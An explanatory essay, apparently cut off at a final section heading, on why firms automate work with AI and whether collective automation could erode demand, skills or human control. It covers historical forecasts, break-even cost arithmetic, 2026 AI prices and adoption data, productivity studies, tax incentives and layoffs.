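# Why firms automate human labour with AI, and whether doing so could destroy what they depend on

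## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Firms automate when a machine can do a piece of work for less than an employee costs. For most of industrial history, machines took over physical work such as spinning, weaving and ploughing. Liu (2025) notes in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* that professional workers were largely safe because no machine could do their cognitive work. Computers began to change that, and artificial intelligence (AI) has taken the change much further. Large language models, programs that learn from huge bodies of text and then produce text or computer code, now do part of the work of translators, programmers and customer-support staff.

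Some economists think this ordinary motive could end badly for the firms themselves. A firm that leaves work with people while its rivals give it to machines has higher costs and loses profit or sales. So each firm automates what it can, bodily work first and cognitive work later, and no firm answers for the total. Yet firms depend on things that no single one of them maintains, such as customers with money and a supply of skilled people, and many separately sensible decisions might wear those things away. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, put the version about customers most bluntly: at the limit, firms automate their way to "boundless productivity and zero demand". They point to the payments company Block, which in February 2026 cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that most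 companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. (A chief executive's explanation of his own layoffs is weak evidence about their cause, but it does show how managers now talk about the choice.)

A firm that seeks profit has reason not to destroy what it depends on. It needs customers next year as well as this year and staff who can fix what breaks, and it would earn nothing in a ruined society. Its owners have a lot to lose, so they should look ahead and stop. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that rational firms that foresee the damage should hold back, and ask why they would automate anyway. How strong the case for restraint is depends on the kind of damage and who bears it.

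### Four meanings of "self-destructive"

Public debate uses the word for at least four different outcomes.

- Firms could lose their customers. Workers are also shoppers, and people who lose their wages buy less. To test this, one has to find out how much of the lost income comes back through new jobs or benefits, and how much of the extra profit the owners spend.
- Capital could lose its source of profit. Karl Marx argued that profit comes from paying workers less than the value they add, so that production with fewer workers has less to draw profit from. The test is whether profit rates really fall as firms put more machinery behind each worker, and whether Marx's account of value is right in the first place.
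- Firms and societies could lose skills they still need. A law firm that gives software the routine drafting its trainees used to do may find, fifteen years on, that it has no senior lawyers who can spot the software's mistakes. Here the evidence has to come from studies of how people learn and forget.
- People could lose control, or their lives. If machines take the decisions in companies, ministries and armies, people may no longer be able to change course, and in the worst versions they do not survive. Sales and profits could look excellent until quite late, so economic statistics are a poor test. What matters is how the machines behave and who can still overrule them.

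We can infer little about one of these outcomes from evidence about the others. Consumer spending can be strong even if a generation of lawyers never learned to draft. The profit motive also gives firms more reason to prevent some of these outcomes than others. A law firm that neglects its own trainees suffers much of the harm itself, but when a retailer's former staff stop shopping at a competitor, the competitor loses the sales.

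### The basic terms

A task is a unit of work that either a person or a machine can do, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Automation moves a task from a person to a machine, as when a small bakery buys a mixer to knead dough or starts using software to order flour. The baker may well keep her job, since her other tasks remain. But sometimes very little work remains for people. The economist Wassily Leontief wrote in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) that a million long-distance telephone calls had once needed several thousand operators, then several hundred ten years later, and only a few dozen by the time he was writing.

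Capital means the bakery's mixer, oven, software and premises, and also the shares that give someone a claim on them. The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital. If the bakery has £100,000 a year left after paying for flour and power, and £60,000 of that goes to wages, its labour share is 60 per cent. If new machines raise the total to £120,000 and wages to £66,000, the workers earn more but the labour share falls to 55 per cent. Economists calculate the same ratio for whole countries.

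An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the person who decides. For example, when a bakery's van blocks the street every morning, other drivers lose time but the bakery loses nothing.

The marginal propensity to consume is the share of extra income that a person spends rather than saves. If a shop assistant would spend £90 of an extra £100 and a wealthy shareholder would spend £30, their propensities are 0.9 and 0.3. Moving £100 from the assistant to the shareholder then reduces their combined spending by £60, at least at first.

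### What is best for one firm and best for all

These ideas make it possible to say when foresight would fail to stop a firm. Suppose that two rival supermarkets are the main employers in a town and that their staff do their shopping in both. Each makes a profit of £20,000 a week. Either one could automate and save £8,000 a week in costs. Its former staff would then spend £10,000 a week less, and the loss would fall equally on the two shops, £5,000 each. One supermarket's weekly profit, in thousands of pounds, depends on both decisions:

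| | The rival keeps its staff | The rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its staff | 20 | 15 |
| This firm automates | 23 | 18 |

If the rival keeps its staff, automating raises this firm's profit from 20 to 23. If the rival automates, automating raises this firm's profit from 15 to 18. Automating is more profitable either way, and the rival faces the same choice, so both automate and each ends up with 18 when it could have had 20. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after the story of two suspects who each do better by confessing whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept silent. Both owners can foresee this result and still automate, because £5,000 of the damage from each decision falls on the other owner. A single owner of both shops would weigh the full £10,000 of damage against the £8,000 saved and keep the staff.

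The result depends heavily on how much automation saves, though. If it saved £12,000, both shops would end up with £22,000 and the owners would be better off than at the start, whatever had happened to the staff. If it saved £4,000, neither shop would automate. Both owners choose to automate and end up worse off only when the saving is larger than the firm's own share of the lost sales but smaller than the whole loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas build their model of many competing firms on this structure, and much of the later argument is about whether real economies fall inside that range.

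### Ricardo, Keynes and Leontief

Fears about machinery have a long record, and three forecasts by well-known economists are worth checking against what followed.

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, trace this confidence to cotton spinning, where machines had made yarn so cheap that handloom weaving boomed and employed the displaced spinners. By 1821 Ricardo had changed his mind. That year he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, with the example of a capitalist who has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays for labour. Each year his men produce food and necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves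 him a profit of £2,000. One year he sets half the men to building a machine, and ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of food and necessaries. After he takes out his usual £2,000 to live on, £5,500 remains to employ labour the next year, down from £13,000. With the machine, the smaller workforce produces £7,500 of goods, so his profit is still £2,000.

In Ricardo's example, the capitalist loses nothing, but more than half of the fund that paid the workers is gone. Ricardo concluded that the workers' hostility to machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error". His example shows machinery harming workers, but not firms destroying themselves. He qualified his conclusion by writing that he had imagined a sudden invention, whereas real ones come gradually, and that the savings from cheaper goods would in time create new demand for labour. He also argued that a country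 could not safely discourage machines, because the capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home.

The weavers' experience was close to what he feared. As power looms spread, a handloom weaver's weekly wage fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, in the series that Acemoglu and Johnson use, and its purchasing power more than halved. The records are imperfect, and weavers petitioning Parliament had some reason to exaggerate, but several independent sources show the collapse. Employment figures alone would not have revealed the damage, because the number of handloom weavers rose from about 184,000 to about 240,000 as they had little other work to go to. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, new kinds of work did not become widespread until after about 1850, too late for most of the people who had lost their living.

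John Maynard Keynes was far more optimistic in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), although he wrote it during the Depression. He popularised the term "technological unemployment" for unemployment that arises because people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times higher, and that people might share out the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week.

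The short working week has not arrived. By Leontief's figures, the average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but was still 41.8 in 1977. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes this to the well-off taking most of the productivity gains since the 1980s. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) argues instead that people came to want things that did not exist when Keynes wrote, such as modern medicine and information technology, and kept working to pay for them. Both explanations may be true, but the second matters more here because much of the new employment also came from new wants.

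Leontief was the most pessimistic of the three, and for the longest time. In 1952, in a passage that Acemoglu and Restrepo quote in *The race between machines and humans*, he wrote that he did not see how new industries could employ everybody who wanted a job. Thirty years later he argued that past experience was no longer a safe guide, because machines that replaced muscle were giving way to machines that did the work of the nervous system. His best-known comparison, in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), was between workers and horses, whose role in farming shrank until tractors replaced them altogether. He thought lower pay would not save workers' jobs, just as feeding horses fewer oats would not have delayed their replacement by tractors. He saw one large difference, that people can vote, and he wanted them to use their votes to get shorter hours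 and support for family incomes.

When Leontief published his warning in September 1982, unemployment in the United States was above 10 per cent and had been rising from one business cycle to the next. That rise then stopped, and Conversable Economist points out that the rate was at or below 5.5 per cent for several long stretches over the following three decades. Leontief's forecast of mass unemployment was wrong, but the same article credits him with being right that income inequality would widen and low-skilled workers would lose ground.

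### If machines can also do the new tasks

The history of horses is more instructive than Leontief made it, because demand for horses, like demand for workers, grew with new technology for a long time. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how railways cut the number of coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from twenty-nine a day in 1830 to one in 1833, but created so much local carrying to and from stations that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to the passage by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. An observer in 1900 could have said that forecasts of the horse's decline had always been wrong. But the internal combustion engine could do almost everything a horse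 did, including the newer jobs, and by 1960 the American horse population was 85 per cent below its peak.

In *The Race Between Man and Machine*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that people differ from horses because people have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it, even if they are worse at everything. Some economists go further and argue that there will always be useful work for most people, because everyone must have a comparative advantage in something.

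That argument leaves out pay, as the horse essay shows. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles, and a tractor can plough five acres or haul fifty. The horse's comparative advantage is in ploughing. A farmer with three acres to plough should give the horse one of them, which frees the tractor for ten more ton-miles of haulage. But if those ten ton-miles earn less than it costs to keep the horse for a day, the farmer does better to get rid of it. Comparative advantage guarantees that there is something for the horse to do, but not that the work will cover its keep. People may fare better than horses, because AI might lower the cost of living much more broadly than tractors lowered the cost of keeping a horse, as the essay's author concedes in discussion. Unlike horses, people also own property.

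Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) do not treat the human advantage as permanent either. The published version of their model has two possible long-run outcomes. In one, automation lowers the cost of producing with labour, which makes further automation less attractive and creating new tasks for people more attractive, so the two kinds of innovation stay in balance. In the other, capital is so cheap relative to wages that firms automate every task. The weavers' grandchildren found work because nobody had a machine for the jobs that appeared after 1850. If a machine could learn each new job as soon as a firm thought of it, and cost less than a person needs to live on, firms would use the machine for that job from the start.

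## How a firm decides whether a machine should do the work

A firm deciding whether to automate a task compares the wage cost with the full cost of having a machine do the task. The wage cost includes pay, payroll taxes, benefits and supervision. The price of the machine or AI model may be a small part of the full machine cost, because the firm also has to connect the system to its records and rearrange the work around it (integration), pay someone to check the results, and bear the cost of errors that nobody catches. The cost saving per task is the wage cost minus the full machine cost.

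### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm pays $2.50 for an employee to answer a customer's request. An AI system costs $0.50 per attempt, successful or not. Each failure costs $6, made up of $2.50 for an employee to deal with the request after all and $3.50 in refunds and lost goodwill. If the system succeeds in a share *p* of cases, the average cost of a request is

0.50 + 6 × (1 − *p*).

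This is less than $2.50 only if fewer than a third of attempts fail, so the AI saves money only if it succeeds more than about 67 per cent of the time. The break-even success rate is 1 − (*w* − *a*)/*f*, where *w* is the wage cost, *a* is the cost of an attempt and *f* is the cost of a failure.

| Success rate | AI at $0.50 an attempt | AI at $0.25 an attempt | AI at $0.50, every answer checked |
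|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $2.90 | $2.65 | $2.30 |
| 70% | $2.30 | $2.05 | $2.05 |
| 90% | $1.10 | $0.85 | $1.55 |

If the AI succeeds 60 per cent of the time, it costs more than the employee even if its price is halved. Raising the success rate to 70 per cent makes it cheaper than the employee without any price cut. Even if the AI were free, it would have to succeed 58 per cent of the time for the firm to break even.

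The cost of a failure matters as much as how often it happens. If the system detects that it can't answer and hands the customer over at once, a failure costs only the $2.50 of an employee's time, and the break-even rate drops to 20 per cent. If a wrong answer costs $40, as it might for a disputed insurance claim, the rate rises to 95 per cent. A password reset is therefore a much better candidate for automation than a disputed claim, even if the AI attempt costs the same for both.

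The last column adds an employee who checks every answer, at $0.80 each, and catches every mistake before the customer sees it. Checking saves money until the system's success rate reaches about 77 per cent. Above that, the firm spends less if it drops the checker and accepts the remaining mistakes. A cost-minimising firm may therefore remove human oversight because the machine has improved, even though it is still far from perfect.

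Integration is mostly a one-off cost, which favours large firms. If a system succeeds 85 per cent of the time without checking, each request saves $1.10, so a firm that spends $60,000 on setup needs about 55,000 requests to recover the cost. That takes a little over three months for a firm with 200,000 requests a year and eleven years for one with 5,000. Svanberg and colleagues made the same point in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), a study of computer vision from the time when a firm usually had to build its own system. In their example, a bakery with five bakers could save about $14,000 a year by automating the visual inspection of ingredients, far less than the system would cost. They estimated that the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23 per cent of the wages paid for tasks that computer vision could do. That figure is out of date now that firms can rent a general-purpose model by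 the request, but small firms still have fewer requests over which to spread the setup cost.

A firm can also pay for some extra reliability. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports tests of an AI coding agent on five programming tasks, with different amounts of "thinking", the text a model produces before it answers. On one task, given only the original description of the problem, the agent succeeded 47 per cent of the time at the lowest setting and 99 per cent at the higher ones. Clearer instructions helped as much as extra thinking, giving a success rate of 99.6 per cent. On the other four tasks, the agent did well at every setting. In the invented firm, raising the success rate from 47 to 99 per cent would cut the average cost per request from $3.68 to $1.06, even if each attempt cost twice as much.

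More computing power does not yet make AI reliable enough to do everything an employee does. In November 2026 the research institute Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two in its index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

### What AI costs in 2026

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text roughly the length of a short word. Everyone agrees that a given level of ability has become cheaper per token, but they disagree about how much cheaper a finished piece of work has become.

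In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models through three standard tests, in science, mathematics and software engineering, by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest listed price. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. The cost of running the best available models rose by a factor of three to eighteen a year over the same period, because those models were larger and did more reasoning. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling by a factor of thirteen a year.

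Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gets a much smaller number. He matched 21,024 posted prices to a scale of model ability and found that the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 10 to 59 per cent, and the price did not fall at all over the last seven months. An earlier version also reported a fall in the price per completed task. Zhu withdrew that result in November 2026 because he had measured tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and applied that measurement to all the earlier months. His data therefore don't show whether the price of a completed task rose or fell.

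Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Epoch tracks the lowest price at which any model reaches a fixed level of performance, while Zhu tracks listed prices across the whole market. Zhu acknowledges that his per-task figures cannot test Epoch's estimate, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest prices. Epoch's measure is the better guide for a firm with a fixed and well-understood task, such as answering routine requests, because the firm can switch to a cheaper model as soon as one is good enough. A firm that keeps buying the best model to reduce failures may see its bill go up.

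The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent AI progress relies heavily on spending more computation each time a model is used, which firms would have to keep paying for. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the burden may be short-lived, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls so quickly. That seems right for a task whose required standard stays the same, but falling costs help less when firms respond to each better model by giving it harder work.

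*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that one software company's spending on the coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per finished change to the code rose more than tenfold, to roughly $19. Most of the increase probably came from developers handing over more work, and $856 is still a small fraction of what a software engineer costs in a month. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that about 20 per cent of respondents' organisations had limited their use of AI because of running costs.

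### Software and robots

Once a firm has a system that can answer one customer's request, it can use the same software to answer a million. Each running copy needs computing power, but the supply is growing fast. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

Physical work needs a machine wherever the work is done. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a robot costs $150,000 including its gripper, safety barriers and programming, lasts six years and needs $15,000 of upkeep a year. It then costs $40,000 a year, which is $20 an hour over a single shift of 2,000 hours a year and under $7 an hour over three shifts. If a worker costs $18 an hour, the robot saves money in a factory that runs three shifts but loses money in one that runs a single shift. A firm that doubles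 its output also has to buy a second robot.

Robots have become much cheaper to buy. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid household robot, at $20,000, with the first deliveries due in 2026. That is less than a year's pay for most full-time workers in rich countries. But 1X planned to have an employee steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned, so some human labour was still needed. Robots' mistakes can also break things or injure people, so firms need them to be more reliable. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, about the same as in the year before. Robot sales and computing capacity are not directly comparable, but flat robot sales alongside a 4.6-fold rise in computing capacity are consistent with the difference in costs.

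### How many firms use AI

The best figures for the United States come from a survey that the Census Bureau sends to a representative sample of businesses every two weeks. According to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 per cent of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. A Bureau of Economic Analysis study put the share at just over 21 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, according to the trade publication TechInformed.

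Comparisons with earlier years need care because the survey question changed in November 2025. It had covered whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now covers use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used AI only for its accounts could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, based on the old wording alone.

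Larger firms use AI more, as set-up costs would suggest. In August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest employers used it, compared with more than a third of the largest, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. Weighting firms by the number of people they employ raises the overall share from 18 to 32 per cent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper. These figures don't measure automation directly, because a firm counts as a user even if one manager drafting emails with a chatbot is its only use of AI.

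### What firms get for the money

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. At organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent of respondents reported using AI agents beyond the trial stage, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. The share of respondents who credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax was 37 per cent, about the same as the year before, although 80 per cent said that AI had made them personally more productive. These answers are opinions, but McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has little reason to understate the returns.

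Software firms can be studied more closely, because programmers' tools record almost everything they do. The company that He and colleagues studied paid for AI tools without limits, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output within twelve months. Output was measured in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3.

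To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that output rose 46 per cent at the level of use reached in April 2026. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the true effect could be smaller. Two stricter methods gave much smaller average effects, one only weakly significant and the other not significant. The researchers think those methods attribute some of AI's effect to general changes over time. The gain was about 44 per cent in newer parts of the code but only 12 per cent, and statistically uncertain, in older parts.

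People could not keep up with reviewing the extra code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. AI-written code may also take more checking than human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds when the code came from AI. A manager who counted only finished changes would have missed the added burden on reviewers. Developers did not later undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would not detect code that is merely hard to maintain.

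*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the work through to the finished product. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and compares each one who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. After adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers saved 180 per cent more batches of code. They worked on 50 per cent more projects but published only 30 per cent more releases, the packaged versions that others can install. The number of new apps rose in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not.

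Their explanation is that writing code is one stage in a chain, and people still do much of the reviewing, testing and releasing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output at one stage and human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another, and 0.25 is low. Suppose a product needs two stages that count equally, with this elasticity between them. If AI made the first stage infinitely productive while human effort at the second stayed the same, total output would rise by a factor of 2^(1/3), or only 26 per cent. Further gains would have to come from the second stage. This limit could loosen quickly if AI takes over more of the reviewing, as it had already done at the company He and colleagues studied.

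These results explain how a tool can make employees much faster without raising profits much. They also suggest that a firm can easily overestimate how much it saves per task if it measures the stage the machine speeds up but not the next one.

### Rivals, investors and taxes

Firms do not always calculate whether AI is worth using before they adopt it. According to He and colleagues, the online-shop platform Shopify expected every employee to use AI effectively, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Managers who fear falling behind may prefer to adopt early and find out later which tasks were worth it. That can be sensible, since skill with the tools takes time to build. In the company with the doubling target, output barely changed when the order came. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising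 as they used it more.

Investors can push in the same direction. Block's share price rose sharply after it announced its layoffs. Such a rise shows that investors expected higher profits than before, not that the cuts will work. But executives who own shares gain from it immediately, and executives at other firms can see this.

Taxes also affect whether a machine is cheaper than an employee. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. They estimated that the rate on equipment and software was about 10 per cent in the 2010s and about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. Suppose a task costs $100 with an employee and $110 with a machine before tax. A 28 per cent tax on labour and a 5 per cent tax on the machine raise those costs to $128 and $115.50. The firm buys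 the machine, although the machine uses more resources than the employee would.

In their model, moving to the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4 per cent. An economist who wants light taxes on investment could answer that the same rules also encourage firms to buy machines that make workers more productive. The result depends heavily on which kind of machine firms buy, and the model has to rely on an assumption about that.

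Later law has preserved equipment's tax advantage over labour. The 2017 reform let firms deduct the whole cost of new equipment from taxable profit in the first year, which is worth more to them than deducting it gradually. That allowance began to shrink in 2023, but the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 restored it in full and made it permanent. The estimate of 5 per cent is therefore probably closer to today's rate than the 10 per cent of the 2010s. The allowance makes no direct difference to AI that a firm rents by the token, because the firm deducts both the AI bill and wages as running costs. Rented AI's remaining tax advantage over labour is that no payroll tax is due on it.

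### Layoffs and reversals

The most visible decisions are the layoffs that companies attribute to AI. Business Today (2026), in an article on the paper by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, reports more than 100,000 technology layoffs in 2025, with AI cited as a key driver in more than half the cases. Some of these attributions may be inaccurate, because a chief executive who says that AI has made staff unnecessary sounds forward-looking, while one who blames overhiring or weak sales has to admit a mistake or bad news.

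AI may have allowed Block to work with fewer people when it cut jobs in February 2026, but the company might have made cuts anyway after hiring so quickly. It had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and nearly 13,000 four years later. Even after the cuts, it was larger than it had been before the pandemic.

The evidence from Salesforce, a software company, is more specific. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that its customer-support staff had fallen from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling much of the work. AI can plausibly do customer support, and Salesforce moved some of the staff to other jobs, as one would expect if there were less support work for them to do. But Salesforce sells AI agents for customer support, so Benioff's account also advertised its product. According to a later Business Today headline, Benioff called AI a "lazy way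 out" as an explanation for technology layoffs in general.

Surveys suggest that cuts because of AI are real but less common than managers expect. In the McKinsey survey of 2025, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. A year later, Tinkoff and colleagues found that only 14 per cent reported a reduction, and two-thirds reported little or no change. Even so, 39 per cent now expected a reduction in the year to come. The earlier forecasts were too high by a factor of about two, which is a reason to discount the new ones, though the tools have also improved since. (What such cuts add up to across the economy depends on hiring elsewhere, too.)

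Some firms have reversed decisions to automate. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered service quality, and that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts in August 2025. It had said that an AI voice system was reducing call numbers, but the staff union disputed this, and the bank conceded that the jobs were not redundant.

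In terms of the worked example, these firms had overestimated the success rate or underestimated the cost of a failure. Klarna had a profit motive to correct its mistake within about fifteen months, because the unhappy customers were its own. It kept the assistant and added people for the cases the assistant handled badly, which may well be the cheapest arrangement. At the Commonwealth Bank, it took a union as well as a manager reading the figures to correct the mistake. How common such reversals are is hard to say, since companies announce efficiency more readily than rehiring.

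Losing money leads a firm to correct a mistake if it notices the loss, bears it, and can still undo the decision. All three conditions hold when the mistake is poor customer service. They may not hold when it is code that nobody has read properly, if problems start after the people who understood the system have left. A firm also does not bear the loss when its former employees spend less and its rivals' sales fall as a result.

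## What automation does to jobs, wages and the labour share

A firm that automates a task considers only what it saves on that task. Whether workers in general gain or lose depends on how much total output rises, how many tasks remain for people, and whether new ones appear. Acemoglu and Restrepo built their model of automation around these three factors, and most economists who study the question now use some version of it.

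### The task model

Every task in the economy can be ordered from those that suit machines best to those that suit people best. Firms use machines for the tasks up to some boundary and people for the rest. The boundary lies where machines and people cost the same, or earlier if no machine can yet do the next task. Better or cheaper machines move the boundary towards the tasks that suit people best.

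Shifting tasks from people to machines has two opposing effects on wages. The displacement effect is the resulting fall in demand for labour. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour in the remaining tasks, which occurs because cheaper production makes people richer and they buy more of everything. Other innovations create tasks that people do better than machines, and the rise in demand for labour that follows is called the reinstatement effect.

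The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker:

wage = labour share × (output ÷ number of workers).

The average wage equals the labour share of output multiplied by output per worker. Automation lowers the labour share and raises output per worker, so the wage rises only if output per worker grows by a larger proportion than the labour share falls.

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and spends the same amount on each. People do 60 and machines do 40, so the labour share is 60 per cent. A hundred workers produce £5 million a year and earn £30,000 each. Firms then automate one more task, which cuts the labour share to 59 per cent. Output has to grow by about 1.7 per cent (60/59 − 1) to keep the wage at £30,000. The table shows what happens if the total stock of machines stays fixed and every displaced worker finds work on another task.

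| | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | £5,000,000 | 60% | £30,000 |
| The machine costs 5% less than the worker | £5,001,500 | 59% | £29,510 |
| The machine costs 90% less than the worker | £5,115,000 | 59% | £30,180 |
| The machine costs 5% less, and a new human task replaces an old machine task | £5,001,500 | 60% | £30,010 |

Output rises in every case, but the wage falls by 1.6 per cent with the mediocre machine because the displaced workers move into the 59 remaining tasks, where each additional worker adds less than before. In this example, the wage rises without new tasks only if the machine costs less than about a fifth as much as the worker.

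Acemoglu and Restrepo call mediocre machines, such as self-service checkouts and automated telephone menus, "so-so" automation. A firm has reason to adopt a machine even if it is barely cheaper than the worker. Such a machine displaces as much labour as a very good one, but it creates hardly any of the extra wealth that would raise demand for labour elsewhere. In the previous section's customer-service example, an AI system that succeeded 70 per cent of the time took over most of the requests but saved the firm only 8 per cent. Workers who lose a task to a machine are therefore better off if the machine is very good, at least while plenty of other tasks remain.

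A serious objection to the pessimistic case is that the stock of machines does not stay fixed. Automation raises the return on machines, so their owners build more of them. If they keep building until the return falls back to its old level, competition passes the whole saving on to workers, because labour is then the only scarce input. The wage in the example would then be about £30,030 with the mediocre machine and £31,200 with the good one. This is a strong argument about the average wage in the long run. But it assumes a single kind of worker who earns the same everywhere, and the handloom weavers' experience shows that people whose skill has lost its value can wait a long time to benefit.

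New tasks, the other route to recovery, have been important. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that displacement reduced American labour demand by 0.48 per cent a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent. From 1987 to 2017, displacement sped up to 0.70 per cent a year and reinstatement slowed to 0.35 per cent. Because nobody has a record of every task over those seventy years, they inferred both effects from changes in industries' labour shares that wages and the price of capital could not explain. If a few firms in an industry gained the power to raise prices, this method could wrongly attribute the resulting fall in its labour share to automation.

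*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation. It separates employment at existing American firms from employment at firms that started after 1978. Each cohort of new firms kept about 80 per cent of its initial jobs, so successive cohorts added up to a large amount of employment. Data on the established firms alone would have shown the losses but missed much of the job creation that offset them.

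### When one firm's saving is a loss to society

The supermarkets in the first section automated too much because each ignored the sales its rival would lose. A firm with no rivals can also automate too much from society's point of view, if the wage it pays is more than the worker's time is worth elsewhere.

Suppose a warehouse pays a worker £30 an hour for a task, and the worker's next-best job would pay £22 an hour, the value of what they would produce there. If a machine can do the task for £26 an hour, the firm saves £4 an hour by using it, but the worker loses £8. Society is £4 an hour worse off overall, because it spends £26 on a machine to free labour that produces only £22 elsewhere.

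Economists call the extra £8 a rent. Workers may earn one because they have a strong union, or because the employer pays above the going rate to discourage people from leaving. Rents make a task especially attractive to automate, since the firm saves the rent as well as any real saving in resources. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that firms tend to automate such tasks, and that the resulting waste cancelled more than half of the productivity gain from automation in the United States between 1980 and 2016. The payroll taxes discussed in the previous section distort the firm's choice in the same way as a rent. The warehouse example leaves out the extra sales that would make up part of the loss if competition turned the £4 saving into lower prices.

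Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi identify a different problem, one of timing, in *Inefficient Automation* (2025). Automation usually costs money now and pays off later. A firm compares the two using the market interest rate, which reflects the patience of people who can save and borrow freely. Displaced workers often can't. They need time to retrain or find another occupation, and banks rarely lend against wages they might earn years later, so the workers have to cut their spending in the meantime. A pound today is therefore worth far more to them than the interest rate implies. Firms automate faster than they would if they took this into account.

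In Beraja and Zorzi's model, giving displaced workers credit or insurance helps, but a government that cannot fully make up for workers' lack of credit should also slow automation, even if it has no wish to redistribute income. Slowing automation still brings worthwhile gains when social insurance is generous.

These are reasons to think that firms automate more than is good for society. But the firm that automates still gains from it, so these reasons do not make automation self-destructive.

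### The gap among young workers

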